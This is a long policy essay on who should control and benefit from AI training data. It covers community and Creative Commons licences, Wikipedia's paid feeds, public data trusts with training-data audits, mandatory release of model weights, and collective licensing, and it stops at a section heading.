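A data owner could attach similar terms to a dataset, but would then have to find out how customers were using a model trained on it. Reporting duties are easier to check. Bot Populi describes one licence that requires users of a dataset to assess the social and environmental effects of their use and publish the findings.

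The Allen Institute for AI tried a more ambitious approach with its impact licence, which sorted datasets into low, medium and high risk, required anyone who built on them to report new uses, and provided for a public register of violators. The institute first released Dolma, its large open training set, under this licence. According to Chandrasekhar, it moved Dolma to a more permissive licence after pushback from the community. The objections came from the people who most wanted an open dataset. The institute had no leverage over anyone else, since a company that disliked the terms could collect much the same web pages itself.

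### Communities that hold the only copy

Some collections are harder for developers to replace. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has collected recordings of the Māori language and used them to build its own speech recognition. It shares data and tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the recordings' guardian, not their owner, so it decides who may use them and expects the benefits to return to Māori people. Its reasoning resembles the "paradox of open", because those with the most computing power would gain the most if it simply published the recordings.

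The Nwulite Obodo licence, from the University of Pretoria in South Africa, applies a similar idea to African language data and sets different terms depending on the user's country. Users in developing countries get the data free of royalties. Chandrasekhar's summary says they must also share alike, whereas Bot Populi calls their terms completely permissive. Users from richer countries can be asked for royalties, access to computing infrastructure, know-how or a stronger share-alike commitment. The Esethu Framework, also African, lets researchers and African companies use data freely and charges other companies a fee that funds further data collection.

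Bot Populi reports that many community language projects are now adopting or adapting these licences. Neither it nor Chandrasekhar mentions a court case under any of them, and both list enforcement among the difficulties. But a community that keeps its recordings behind an application process doesn't need to win many lawsuits, because it can refuse the next request, and a company that wants to sell a good Igbo speech product has few other sources of recordings.

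Free substitutes would weaken that position. Google funds Vaani, a project that collects speech in Indian languages and releases it openly, and Microsoft has a similar initiative. If projects like these covered Igbo, a company could decline the licence and use the open recordings. A developer could also distil a model someone else had trained under the licence. Bot Populi notes that some traditional knowledge is legally in the public domain, so a copyright-based licence can't protect it.

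### Creative Commons' move from signals to contracts

Creative Commons began with a system of stated preferences, and its *cc-signals* (2025) proposed four for anyone who looks after a large collection. Under all four, a developer would give credit, which means at least citing the dataset and linking to any page a chatbot looks up to answer a question. One requires only credit. The other three each add a contribution in money or in kind to the collection, a contribution to the commons as a whole, or openness, which means releasing weights, code or data. The collection's keeper would put its choice in robots.txt, in a line that refuses AI use except to developers who meet the terms. Contributions would depend on the developer's means and the scale of its use, and Creative Commons warned collections not to treat them as a business model.

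By April 2026 Creative Commons had decided that this was too weak. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) describes direct and consistent feedback that preferences without enforcement don't shift power. It also explains that Creative Commons didn't rewrite its existing licences because they cover only copyright and people rely on their terms being the same everywhere. The open movement is split, perhaps irreconcilably, between people who think any control beyond copyright is a betrayal and people who think it is essential.

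The replacement is a standard contract for bulk access. A library or archive would offer a fast data feed or a complete download to developers who signed it. The duty to give something back comes from the contract, so it would apply whether or not training needs a copyright licence. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) set out a plan to put more conditions on the heaviest users and exempt public-interest uses entirely. The Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, the Munch Museum and the news site The Conversation were among the organisations that met in Chicago in November to work on the contract, according to Harris's *Advancing CC Signals* (2026). Public testing should start in early 2027, so no developer owes anything under the contract yet.

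Crediting sources has already proved difficult. In May, Creative Commons blamed the lack of attribution in AI products on developers' design choices and insisted that attribution become a requirement. In November it acknowledged that tracing a chatbot's answer to a particular training source generally isn't possible. It is now working on a looser idea, "SourceConnection", which would make a product's links to its sources more visible.

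A contract can't withdraw permissions already granted under an open licence. CC BY-SA forbids anyone who redistributes the licensed text from adding terms that restrict its reuse. A host such as the Wikimedia Foundation, which distributes other people's writing, can probably attach conditions to a premium feed but not to the articles.

### Do stricter terms shrink the commons?

The usual objection to all of these designs is that they fail to stop the companies they target and get in the way of everyone else. Some evidence supports this. Creative Commons reports that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large scientific publisher, now recommends the most restrictive CC licence, which bars commercial use and adaptations. A reader who wants to publish a translation of a paper then needs separate permission, while a developer whose training falls under a copyright exception doesn't. Creative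 Commons reviewed its own advice in September 2026 and still recommends the most flexible licence that suits the author's goals (Harris (2026), in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*).

Leaving the terms alone could also reduce what people share. In *AI and the Destruction of the Creative Commons*, Wisniewski (2026), a programmer who learned from other people's published code, now sees every incentive to keep his own private because nobody seems willing to enforce share-alike terms against AI companies. Anna Tumadóttir, the chief executive of Creative Commons, worries about the same outcome in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026). If people who want to share with conditions can't set any, some of them will stop sharing. A moderate condition could then keep material available that its owner would otherwise lock away, but whether it does so on balance is an unsettled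 empirical question.

Defenders of unenforceable terms reply that such terms work as norms. Creative Commons made this case for its 2025 draft, noting that crawlers mostly respected robots.txt for years without legal compulsion and that lawsuits over CC licences are rare because most people comply. It added that developers who ignore creators' wishes will eventually have less to train on. That is true of developers as a group, but a single developer that gives back bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with its rivals, so self-interest alone won't persuade it. The robots.txt norm also held while search engines sent visitors to the sites they crawled, and chatbots send far fewer. Creative Commons has itself retreated from a norms-only design, which is probably the best evidence that norms are too weak here.

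The argument from bargaining is stronger. When a company asks for a community's recordings, a published licence lets the community open negotiations with a standard list of acceptable returns instead of inventing one. This helps only if the community could also refuse. Vincent concedes in *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* that open data from one group can reduce another group's bargaining power. He wants stricter data rules overall that still let communities publish openly when they choose to. Such rules would preserve places like Wikipedia, but also the free substitutes that developers use to avoid paying.

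### Paying for Wikipedia voluntarily

Some developers do pay for openly licensed text. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, sells fast and reliable feeds of Wikipedia and its sister projects. Google became its first publicly known customer in 2022. In January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity had also signed, along with several smaller companies (Storyboard18's *Wikimedia signs AI partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft as it turns 25*). OpenAI and Anthropic were not among those named.

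These customers are paying for a service, since the articles are free to anyone. A company that scrapes the site has to clean up web pages and keep its copy current, while TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access* describes access that a company can build into its products at scale. The foundation also has reason to want companies to use the service. According to *Mining the commons*, the bandwidth that people and bots use to download its images and videos has risen 50% since January 2024, and scraper bots account for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, publicly urged AI companies to stop scraping and pay for the feed.

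MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* noted that the announcement gave no financial terms, so the payments may cover much of that cost or very little. The deals are evidence that large companies will pay for convenience, but weaker evidence that they will pay for knowledge.

Other voluntary schemes are less advanced. Through its *Global Data Pledge*, AI Commons asks governments, archives and publishers to make their holdings available for AI training on terms that return value to the communities behind them. Before the pledge's planned launch in July 2026, AI Commons was aiming for 20 institutions and listed only the Internet Archive as having signed anything. The institutions make the promises, so developers would owe something only if the institutions wrote it into their terms.

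In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis worry that if the Wikimedia deals succeed, the foundation could come to rely on a few AI companies for much of its budget and find it hard to refuse them anything. They would cap the share that any one company or industry can contribute, give the community of editors oversight of the contracts, and set aside some of the money for Wikipedia's smaller language editions.

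## Could a public body hold the data and set the terms?

A Wikipedia editor who threatens to withdraw one article has no influence over a developer, because the model would be just as good without the article. A public data trust would bargain for all contributors at once. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) gives the most detailed design. A trust could work for material that only a public body has, such as health records. For ordinary web text, it would need a law requiring developers to use it, and a government able to pass that law could demand payment or safety tests without a trust.

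### What the trust would do

Chan and colleagues want a national trust in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain. Its trustees would have a legal duty to act only in the public's interest and would report to the legislature.

The trust would first build a collection at least as good as one a company could gather. It would crawl the web continually, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, and ask users of sites that ban scraping whether they wanted to opt in. It would also collect the ratings and sample answers that paid workers produce for post-training. *Reclaiming the digital commons* (Chan and Bradley, 2023), a short essay on the same proposal, suggests adding material from the BBC and the British Library.

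The proposal also covers user data that companies such as Google and Meta hold, including emails and searches. The government could require these companies to let users transfer their data to the trust, or order the companies to hand it over. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a compulsory transfer may look radical, but they prefer public control to private control that few users meaningfully agreed to. Many people would reasonably want neither a company nor a trust to use their emails for training.

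Commercial developers would need the trust's permission to train on any of this data, but researchers would not, nor would search engines that send readers to the original page. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their model's revenue, at a rate negotiated with the trust. Royalties from an image generator might fund grants to artists, and those from more general models could go to the industries AI disrupts most or to the whole public as a dividend. Chan and colleagues favor royalties because the payments can start immediately and grow as models take over more paid work, whereas a windfall tax would apply only after enormous profits. The trust could also require audits, or require developers to limit how fast customers can generate text, so that flooding the web with junk is harder.

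### Checking what a model learned from

The trust has leverage only if developers train on its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to check this, but they all assume the developer has already promised to comply.

The trust could plant secret phrases in its data to test whether a model was trained on it. For example, many documents might contain "seven copper herons", always followed by the same code word. A model trained on those documents should complete the phrase with the code word, and other models almost never would. The developer must not be able to find the phrases, and the phrases must not make the model worse. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether any method meets all these requirements. A developer that trained on the trust's data could also pass the test even if it trained on its own data too.

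To catch that, the trust could ask for a "proof of learning". The developer would save copies of the weights throughout training and record the data it used between each copy and the next. The trust would repeat the training between some of these copies and check whether it got nearly the same weights. It would also check that the first copy contained only random numbers, since otherwise the developer might have started from a model it had already trained on private data.

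Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the trust has to rerun a sample. Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 stretches and uses private data in 50 of them. A trust that reruns 50 stretches at random has about a 93% chance of hitting at least one of them. If the developer uses private data in only five, the chance falls to about 23%. Sampling would therefore probably catch a developer that adds a second web crawl but miss one that slips in a small, valuable collection. A trust could choose stretches more cleverly than at random, but no known method comes with a formal guarantee.

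The developer might also train one model for inspection and sell another. If it rents computers from a cloud company, that company could compare a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with the fingerprint of the approved model. A developer with its own data centres would not face this check. The trust could instead compare the product's answers with those of the approved model, but only if it holds a copy of the approved weights. Chan and colleagues concede that they have no good answer if nobody outside the developer has a copy.

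Distillation makes this harder, because a developer could train one model on scraped pages and submit a second trained only on the first one's output. If the trust allows machine-written text, it lets in scraped data this way, but if it bans such text, developers must give up something they rely on heavily after pre-training. In 2023, Chan and colleagues worried that synthetic data would weaken a trust's bargaining power, so they wanted governments to set one up early.

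### Why a developer could refuse

Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from its chatbot and the trust asks for 2%, or $400 million. The company can download Common Crawl for free and already has years of its own crawls, so it would be paying only for savings on cleaning and documenting data and for a lower risk of lawsuits. That could be useful to a small developer, but a large one has little reason to pay $400 million for it.

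A label for compliant models, similar to Fair Trade, might give developers another reason to comply. It would work if customers recognised the label, cared about it and spent enough to cover the developer's extra costs. Chan and colleagues admit that the last condition is unproven. They also consider a complete ban on scraping infeasible, partly because researchers and web archivists scrape too.

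That leaves a law forbidding companies to sell models trained on scraped text without the trust's authorisation. It would have to cover models trained abroad, or developers would train them there. It would also have to let the trust license works it doesn't own, since most web pages carry no licence. This would give developers legal certainty, but it would be much less attractive to a publisher that had opted out of AI training and then found the trust selling permission on its behalf. For out-of-copyright books, the law would have to restrict text that anyone is now free to copy. Chan and colleagues leave the legal framework to future work in a shorter workshop paper, but it is the hardest part of the proposal.

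Such a law would also make the trust's collection less important, because a government that can keep a chatbot off the market until a trust approves it can also keep it off until the developer pays a levy. The trust would still provide a negotiator and a well-documented dataset, but its power would attract pressure. Chan and colleagues expect companies to lobby or even corrupt trustees, and governments to demand data for their intelligence services. They propose making the trust independent, like a central bank, and using some of the royalties to cover its costs.

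### What only the state has

*Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) describes a paradox in which the open web is abundant but every large developer uses it, so competitive advantage comes from access to restricted data. A public body's bargaining power therefore depends on holding data that nobody else has.

| Asset | What is scarce | What limits the public body |
| --- | --- | --- |
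| Health records | Nearly all of it | Confidentiality and privacy law |
| National archives | Papers that nobody has scanned and published | The cost of scanning, and some private copyright |
| Public broadcasts | Unreleased recordings | Rights of writers, performers and musicians |
| National libraries | Rare books and old newspapers | Authors and publishers keep the copyright in newer works |
| Official statistics | Individual survey and census answers | Confidentiality; the published tables are already free |

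Health records are the strongest asset on this list, but mostly for medical AI, since a company building a general chatbot can do without them. National libraries have material that would improve almost any language model, but owning a copy of a recent novel doesn't give a library the right to license it.

Public bodies have sometimes given up control of scarce data. Under EU law, exclusive digitisation deals should generally last no more than ten years, but institutions often extend them without further review, according to *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), an article from ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek open-technology association. COMMUNIA wants the EU to ban renewals after ten years.

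### What public bodies can ask for in 2026

In the EU, most public bodies must let people reuse their published data for free or for little more than the cost of supplying it. If a mapping agency spends €50 million on a dataset and €10,000 on sending someone a copy, it can usually charge up to €10,000. Under the Digital Omnibus clause quoted in COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data* (2025), the agency could charge a very large enterprise a higher fee that also covers the cost of collecting and producing the data, plus a reasonable return on investment.

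A public body would face the same difficulty as the trust. Reda (2025), in *Non-CRA*, a mailing-list discussion of the proposal, points out that a large company could copy the openly licensed data from somebody who got it free. Another participant suggested giving everyone a share-alike licence and selling large companies a version without its conditions, which would work only where training needs a licence. COMMUNIA (2026) proposes instead charging for bulk downloads and other access services while leaving the data under an open licence, much as the Wikimedia Foundation does.

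The separate clause on special licence conditions looks unlikely to survive. More than 30 civil society groups signed a letter against it in July, according to Open Future's *Civil Society Calls on the European Parliament to Protect Open Licenses* (2026). ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports that by September, four political groups on the Parliament's lead committees had proposed deleting it, and the centre-right EPP wanted to keep only the higher charges.

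National governments announced their negotiating position in October. It was due in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the Czech trade association AAVIT. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept both clauses and let each country refine the definition of a very large enterprise. The Czech government told the Council it objected to separate national definitions. The negotiators could still change or drop any of this.

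Public bodies have stronger powers over confidential data. Under the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022, they can make users work inside a secure computer system, inspect how they process the data, and forbid results that would harm other people's rights. The June draft keeps these powers and adds higher fees for very large companies. It leaves out confidential material in libraries, archives and museums, mostly because others own the rights to it.

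Health data already comes with reciprocal obligations. UK Biobank, the charity that Chan and Bradley take as a model, holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers. Researchers, including companies, pay for access and must return their results so that others can use them. Findata, a Finnish authority, charges for permits to do research on health and social records. The European Health Data Space, an EU law from 2025, lists training AI as a permitted use of health records and will require users to publish their results within 18 months. Most of these rules apply only from 2029.

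Britain's planned National Data Library, which the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto, would mainly make government data easier to use. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government adopted in January 2025, came closer to Chan and Bradley's idea. It recommended a copyright-cleared collection of British media for AI training, with partners such as the British Library and the BBC, that Britain could license internationally. In June 2025 the government announced a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material. Both the collection and the exchange would sell access, and neither plan made openness or safety testing a condition.

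The Nordic countries have mostly used their collections to get better models in their own languages. In a 2024 experiment by Norway's National Library, copyrighted books and newspapers improved Norwegian language models, although fiction may have made them worse. The government then assigned the library to train Norwegian and Sami models itself. Iceland's approach was even less like a trust. It worked with OpenAI from 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and volunteers helped to train the model. A country with fewer than 400,000 people worries more about developers leaving its language out than about developers using it for free, so it has little bargaining power.

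### Safety testing as the price of access

A trust could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, admit outside evaluators and report serious incidents. Developers would agree to these duties by contract before training begins, so a government wouldn't need to pass a new safety law first.

For general-purpose AI, this is nonetheless a worse approach than ordinary regulation. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and a developer that avoided the trust's data could build an equally dangerous model without having to meet the trust's testing requirements. Attaching safety duties to public data would also give developers a reason to use less of it. The trust's power also falls sharply when training ends. It could demand penalties or withhold the next dataset, but the developer would still have the weights.

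The trust would also have a conflict of interest if its income came from royalties, because blocking a dangerous model would cost it money. Chan and colleagues suggest paying its running costs out of royalties, which would protect it from the government but make this conflict worse.

The EU's AI Act avoids these problems because it applies regardless of which data a developer used. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Outside evaluation is left mostly to the voluntary code of practice, so a data contract could add obligations there, but so could an amendment to the Act.

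Control over data makes more sense when the data itself creates the danger. A government laboratory might hold unpublished results on what makes a virus spread more easily, and it could refuse to share them or demand strict testing and security from anyone who trained on them. Chan and colleagues propose that the trust keep hazardous data separate from its main collection and publish data that helps make models safer, free for everyone.

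Medical AI is another good case because a public health service can be both the source of the data and the main customer. It could hold back some patients' records from training, test the finished model on them, require reports of errors, and refuse to buy the product if the model failed.

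## What would mandatory release of models involve?

A government could require developers who train on material the public wrote to publish their models for everyone to use, instead of charging them money. No legislature appears to have enacted such a rule, and most proposals for one are informal.

The bluntest proposal, *Motion of the day* (2026) on the debating website DebateOS, would require any model trained on public-internet data to be released as open source. A forum thread, *It's all made from our data, anyway*, discusses an article that calls for models to become a "public commons" for the same reason. Researchers who share the moral premise have mostly reached milder conclusions. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) appeals to the shared cultural data behind AI models, but concludes that public bodies should fund and run their own models. *If open source is to win, it must go public*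 (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies should be "encouraged (or required)" to make commitments on openness, but does not explain how a requirement would work.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the AI company Martian, is the most detailed proposal for mandatory release. It would require any company that releases a frontier model (one of the most capable) to also publish a small version of it, to help outside researchers work on safety. The duty would apply whatever data went into the model, so it isn't a reciprocal obligation, but the proposal is still the best available guide to what a release law would have to specify.

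Legislators are mostly working on measures other than mandatory release. In September 2026, American senators proposed disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A separate Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, which is close to the opposite of compelling their release (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The EU's AI Act eases some duties for open-source models and requires only a summary of training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI when they looked in March, before the European Commission could enforce the duty.

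### What a release law would have to specify

A law would first have to define "release". Published weights let other people run and adapt a model. Training code and data let them rebuild it and check what it learned from. Documentation is the cheapest to provide and helps users least. Upadhyay and colleagues ask for the weights of a small "analog", a model card describing how it was made, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or an equivalent. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (roughly, weights) as the frontier model, so a company with a trillion-parameter model would publish one with 5 to 50 billion. Researchers could study the analog, but the public would get little in exchange for public data, because the analog is designed not to substitute for the product.

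Choosing which models to cover is harder. Almost every language model is trained on web data, so a rule for "any model trained on public data" would catch a student's project and a bank's internal fraud detector. A threshold for computing power or revenue would exempt them. The law would also have to cover distilled models, since developers could otherwise use distillation to evade it, as they could with a data trust's terms. But if it covered every model derived from a web-trained one, a hospital that had adapted such a model to its patients' records might have to release its version.

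Companies could be required to release a model at launch, after a fixed delay, or when they retire it. The petition *Join the Movement to Open Sourcing Older AI Models. Transparency and Privacy* asks for release at retirement. Upadhyay and colleagues allow a delay of one to three months, partly so that companies can check the analog for dangerous uses. A mistaken release would be permanent, as even an industry letter in favour of open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), acknowledges.

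The law must also say whether everybody or only approved researchers would receive the models. Declaring models "public domain" wouldn't settle this. A commenter in the forum thread wonders whether the phrase means that companies would have to publish their weights as well as lose trade-secret protection for them. If they only lost the protection, they could still keep the weights on their own servers.

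As penalties, Upadhyay and colleagues suggest fines scaled to the model's impact, temporary bans on new releases, and public notices naming the company. A fine has to exceed what the company gains by keeping its model secret. The AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover, so a company with $20 billion in sales risks at most $600 million. If publishing its best model would cost it $1 billion, it is better off paying the fine. A ban on selling the model would be a much stronger deterrent.

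### Openness as a condition of public money

A government can demand openness much more easily as a condition of funding a model than through a mandate, which would bind companies that never asked it for anything. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, recommends a principle of "public money, public AI", under which publicly funded projects would release their work under open licences. Developers agree to such terms before training starts, and those that dislike them can pay for their own computing.

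Grants of computing time have already produced open models. Tan and colleagues cite BLOOM, trained on a French public supercomputer, and OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions with more than 10 million GPU-hours on public machines (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They admit that the quality of the European models so far is "unremarkable" compared with families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The main limit of grant conditions is that they produce open models but don't open the models that most people use.

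### What Apertus publishes

The Apertus models, built by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL with the national supercomputing centre, show what a full release contains. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which came in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The developers published the weights, copies of the model saved during training, the data preparation scripts, the training code and the tests. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the October 2026 version, which added image and audio understanding. For that version, the developers also published the examples and preference ratings used in post-training.

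The developers don't host all the training data themselves. They list every dataset with its version and licence, and readers get most of the data from the original providers. Some of the image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone rebuilding the model in a few years may find that some images have disappeared. In practice, full release therefore means providing good instructions for building the model and saying where to get the data.

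Apertus, one of the most open models available, was easier to release openly because its developers excluded some kinds of training data. They used no paywalled or private sources, and if a site blocks AI crawlers today, they also discard copies of its pages from before the block. For the new image and audio material, they excluded anything under a non-commercial licence or a share-alike licence, which requires openness in return.

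Anyone who accepts an acceptable-use policy can download the Apertus weights and use them commercially under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But even when compressed to fit on one 96-gigabyte chip, the larger Apertus model is too big for most home computers, and the strongest commercial models are probably far bigger. Tan and colleagues argue that weights alone are "inert" because running them takes hardware. A nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, uses donated computing to offer Apertus free of charge. Without similar services, a release mandate would benefit cloud companies before it benefited the people who wrote the data.

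Training figures for Apertus also suggest that analogs would cost more than Upadhyay and colleagues estimate. They put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, based on 5,700 GPU-hours for the initial training and smaller sums for distillation, safety training and hosting. But they also want the analog to learn from the same data as the frontier model. The extra training for Apertus 1.5's smaller model, on about 4 trillion tokens, took roughly 225,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at their rate of about $12.29 an hour. Their estimate therefore looks about thirty times too low for a model trained on that much text, though $2.8 million is still a small sum for a company that can afford a frontier model.

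### How long would a developer need to keep its model to itself?

Unlike the Swiss developers, a company has to earn back its costs from customers. How much a mandate affects its willingness to invest depends mostly on when it must release its models.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and sells for 18 months before a better one replaces it. While only its developer can offer it, it earns a margin of $100 million a month after running costs. Once rivals can download it, they undercut the price and the margin falls to $20 million. These figures are invented, but they show how the sums work:

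| When the developer must publish | Earned before release | Earned after release | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | $0 | $360 million | –$640 million |
| After 3 months | $300 million | $300 million | –$400 million |
| After 8 months | $800 million | $200 million | $0 |
| After 12 months | $1.2 billion | $120 million | +$320 million |
| Never | $1.8 billion | $0 | +$800 million |

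In general, if a model costs C, sells for L months and earns a monthly margin of m before release and r after it, the developer breaks even with an exclusive period of (C − L × r) ÷ (m − r) months. In this example, that is (1,000 − 18 × 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or eight months.

The length of the exclusive period is very sensitive to r. If customers stay for the reliability, support and connections to other software, and the margin falls only to $50 million, the period shrinks to two months. A company that sells only access to the model has much more to lose from release than one that builds it into an office suite.

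Developers also have to recover the cost of projects that fail. If a quarter of projects produce nothing worth selling, each success has to earn back about $1.33 billion, and the period grows to about 12 months. The cost also includes much more than the final training run. The Apertus 1.5 project received about 9 million GPU-hours, of which the main training runs used only about 2 million. A law that based the period on the published cost of final runs would make it too short.

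I therefore expect a workable delay for full models to be closer to a year than to the three months Upadhyay and colleagues chose for small analogs that don't compete with the product. In this example, the public would then get a model two-thirds of the way through its commercial life. It would still be valuable to researchers and small firms, though it would be about a year old.

Patents involve a similar bargain. An inventor publishes how an invention works and in return can stop others from using it, generally for up to 20 years from the application. Upadhyay and colleagues compare their proposal with the American rules on generic drugs, but a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, whereas an analog is deliberately weaker. The comparison fits delayed release of the full model better. But a patent holder has legal protection against copying, while a developer under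 a release mandate could rely only on secrecy, which distillation can undermine. An inventor can also choose to keep the invention secret instead of patenting it. A government could make a release mandate more like a patent by banning unauthorised distillation during the exclusive period and requiring publication when it ends.

### Trade secrets, property and other people's data

Weights are valuable largely because they are secret, so developers would object that mandatory release destroys a trade secret. But trade-secret law mainly protects against theft and breach of confidence, and the EU's trade secrets directive expressly allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest. Trade agreements may be a bigger obstacle. The EU-UK agreement, for example, generally forbids either side from requiring access to the source code of the other's companies. It is unclear whether weights count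 as source code, but training code probably does.

In the United States, the government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data that a company had submitted to get pesticides approved. The Court found no taking where the company had submitted the data knowing that the government might disclose them, but held that there could be one where the law had promised confidentiality. A mandate that covered only future models would therefore be less vulnerable to a takings claim than one that also covered existing models.

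A company that accepts a valuable benefit on known terms has a weaker claim that mandatory release takes its property. Access to confidential health records is clearly such a benefit, but permission to read web pages that are open to everyone probably isn't. It is also uncertain whether permission to sell a model would count. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege for which the government could demand part of the crop. A government would reply that powerful AI is more like pesticides, which the Court distinguished from raisins because they are hazardous.

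Compensating developers could make a mandate pointless. In the example above, release at launch costs the developer $1.44 billion in lost margin, more than the model cost to develop. A government that had to pay that much could fund its own open model instead, though it might not get one as good.

Publishing the training data would also affect people who aren't party to the bargain. The EU's text and data mining exception doesn't allow developers to republish the works they copy. A developer that put its whole training set online would give away newspapers' articles and expose personal details. If the Munich court was right that memorised lyrics are a copy inside the weights, publishing the weights could infringe copyright too. Training methods can reduce that problem. The Apertus developers leave some tokens out of the model's prediction targets, which makes it much harder for the model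 to learn a passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed recall even of text the model had seen 128 times.

### Must an "open source" model publish its data?

A law requiring "open source" release would use a term whose meaning is still disputed. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires weights, code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must say where to get public datasets and describe the ones they can't share, but they don't have to publish the data.

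Critics on the OSI's forum thought this defeated the purpose of open source. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, one of them compares weights to a compiled program, the version a computer runs, and the data and code to the source code programmers build it from. Sharing a free program without its source has never counted as open source. Another contributor, in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, points out that nobody could rebuild such a model with Wikipedia left out of the training data. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes a related complaint about models released with only their weights. You can run one privately, he told Stanford HAI, but you still can't see what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does.

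Defenders of the OSI's position answer that a stricter rule would exclude almost everyone. A participant in *Training data access* guesses that requiring openly licensed data would rule out 99% of existing models. The same post offers a middle case, ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model. Its training images are not openly licensed, but researchers can apply for access to them and find the model easy to reproduce. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly recommends the OSI's definition, along with open samples, synthetic data or instructions for gated access where developers can't share everything. It treats the norms for open training data as unsettled.

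I think the critics are right that the public would lose something if a mandate covered only a model's weights, because a Wikipedia editor or a novelist could use the model and still not know whether it had learned from their work. I also think the defenders are right that a law couldn't require developers to release all their training data, since a company can't lawfully publish a newspaper's archive. But it can publish its code and a full list of its sources, as the Apertus developers do.

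## How does collective licensing work, and what has it delivered?

Several governments and collecting societies want AI developers to license training data much as cafés license music, by paying one fee that is shared among many copyright owners. Unlike a duty to publish a model, a collective licence compensates only copyright owners, and only with money.

Collecting societies have so far sold licences mostly to schools and businesses that use AI tools, and developers have bought few licences for training. Spain withdrew its plan for a broader scheme, India's has stalled, and Australia is still debating one.

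### Four forms, from voluntary to compulsory

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on the work of 1,000 living novelists, and 600 of them belong to a collecting society.

Under a voluntary licence, members choose whether to let the society license their books for training. The society and the developer negotiate a fee, and either can walk away. The licence doesn't cover the other 400 novelists, so the developer must approach them separately or leave out their books. Members can also withdraw. Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), from the Australian society for text and images, warns that if too many do, the licence can become unviable for the members who stay.

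An extended licence starts with the same negotiation, but the law then applies the agreement to all 1,000 novelists, except any who opt out. The 400 non-members can claim a share of the fee, though the society may have trouble finding them. The Nordic countries developed extended licensing in the 1960s, at first for broadcasting. Since 2019, EU law has let any member state use it where getting permission from each owner would be "typically onerous and impractical".

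Under mandatory collective management, the society alone decides whether to license training for all 1,000 novelists, so it can still refuse or hold out for a higher price. The EU has used this form since 1993 for authors' rights in television programmes that cable companies retransmit.

Under a statutory licence, the law gives permission, so the society loses its veto too and the novelists can only claim payment. Australian schools already use such a licence. A school promises the society fair payment before the amount is set, and the Copyright Tribunal can set it if they fail to agree. In return, teachers can copy text, images and broadcasts for lessons without checking who owns them. Copyright Agency's submission mentions teachers sharing song lyrics from infringing websites. The licence doesn't cover uses that harm an owner in ways money can't repair, such as using Indigenous cultural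 material without following the agreed protocols.

| Form | Who may refuse | Who sets the price | Works by non-members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Each owner, and the society | Society and developer, by negotiation | Not covered |
| Extended | Each owner, by opting out, and the society | Society and developer, by negotiation | Covered unless the owner opts out |
| Mandatory | Only the society | Society and developer, by negotiation | Covered |
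| Statutory | Nobody | The law, or a public authority or tribunal if the two sides can't agree | Covered |

### Voluntary licences have found few developers

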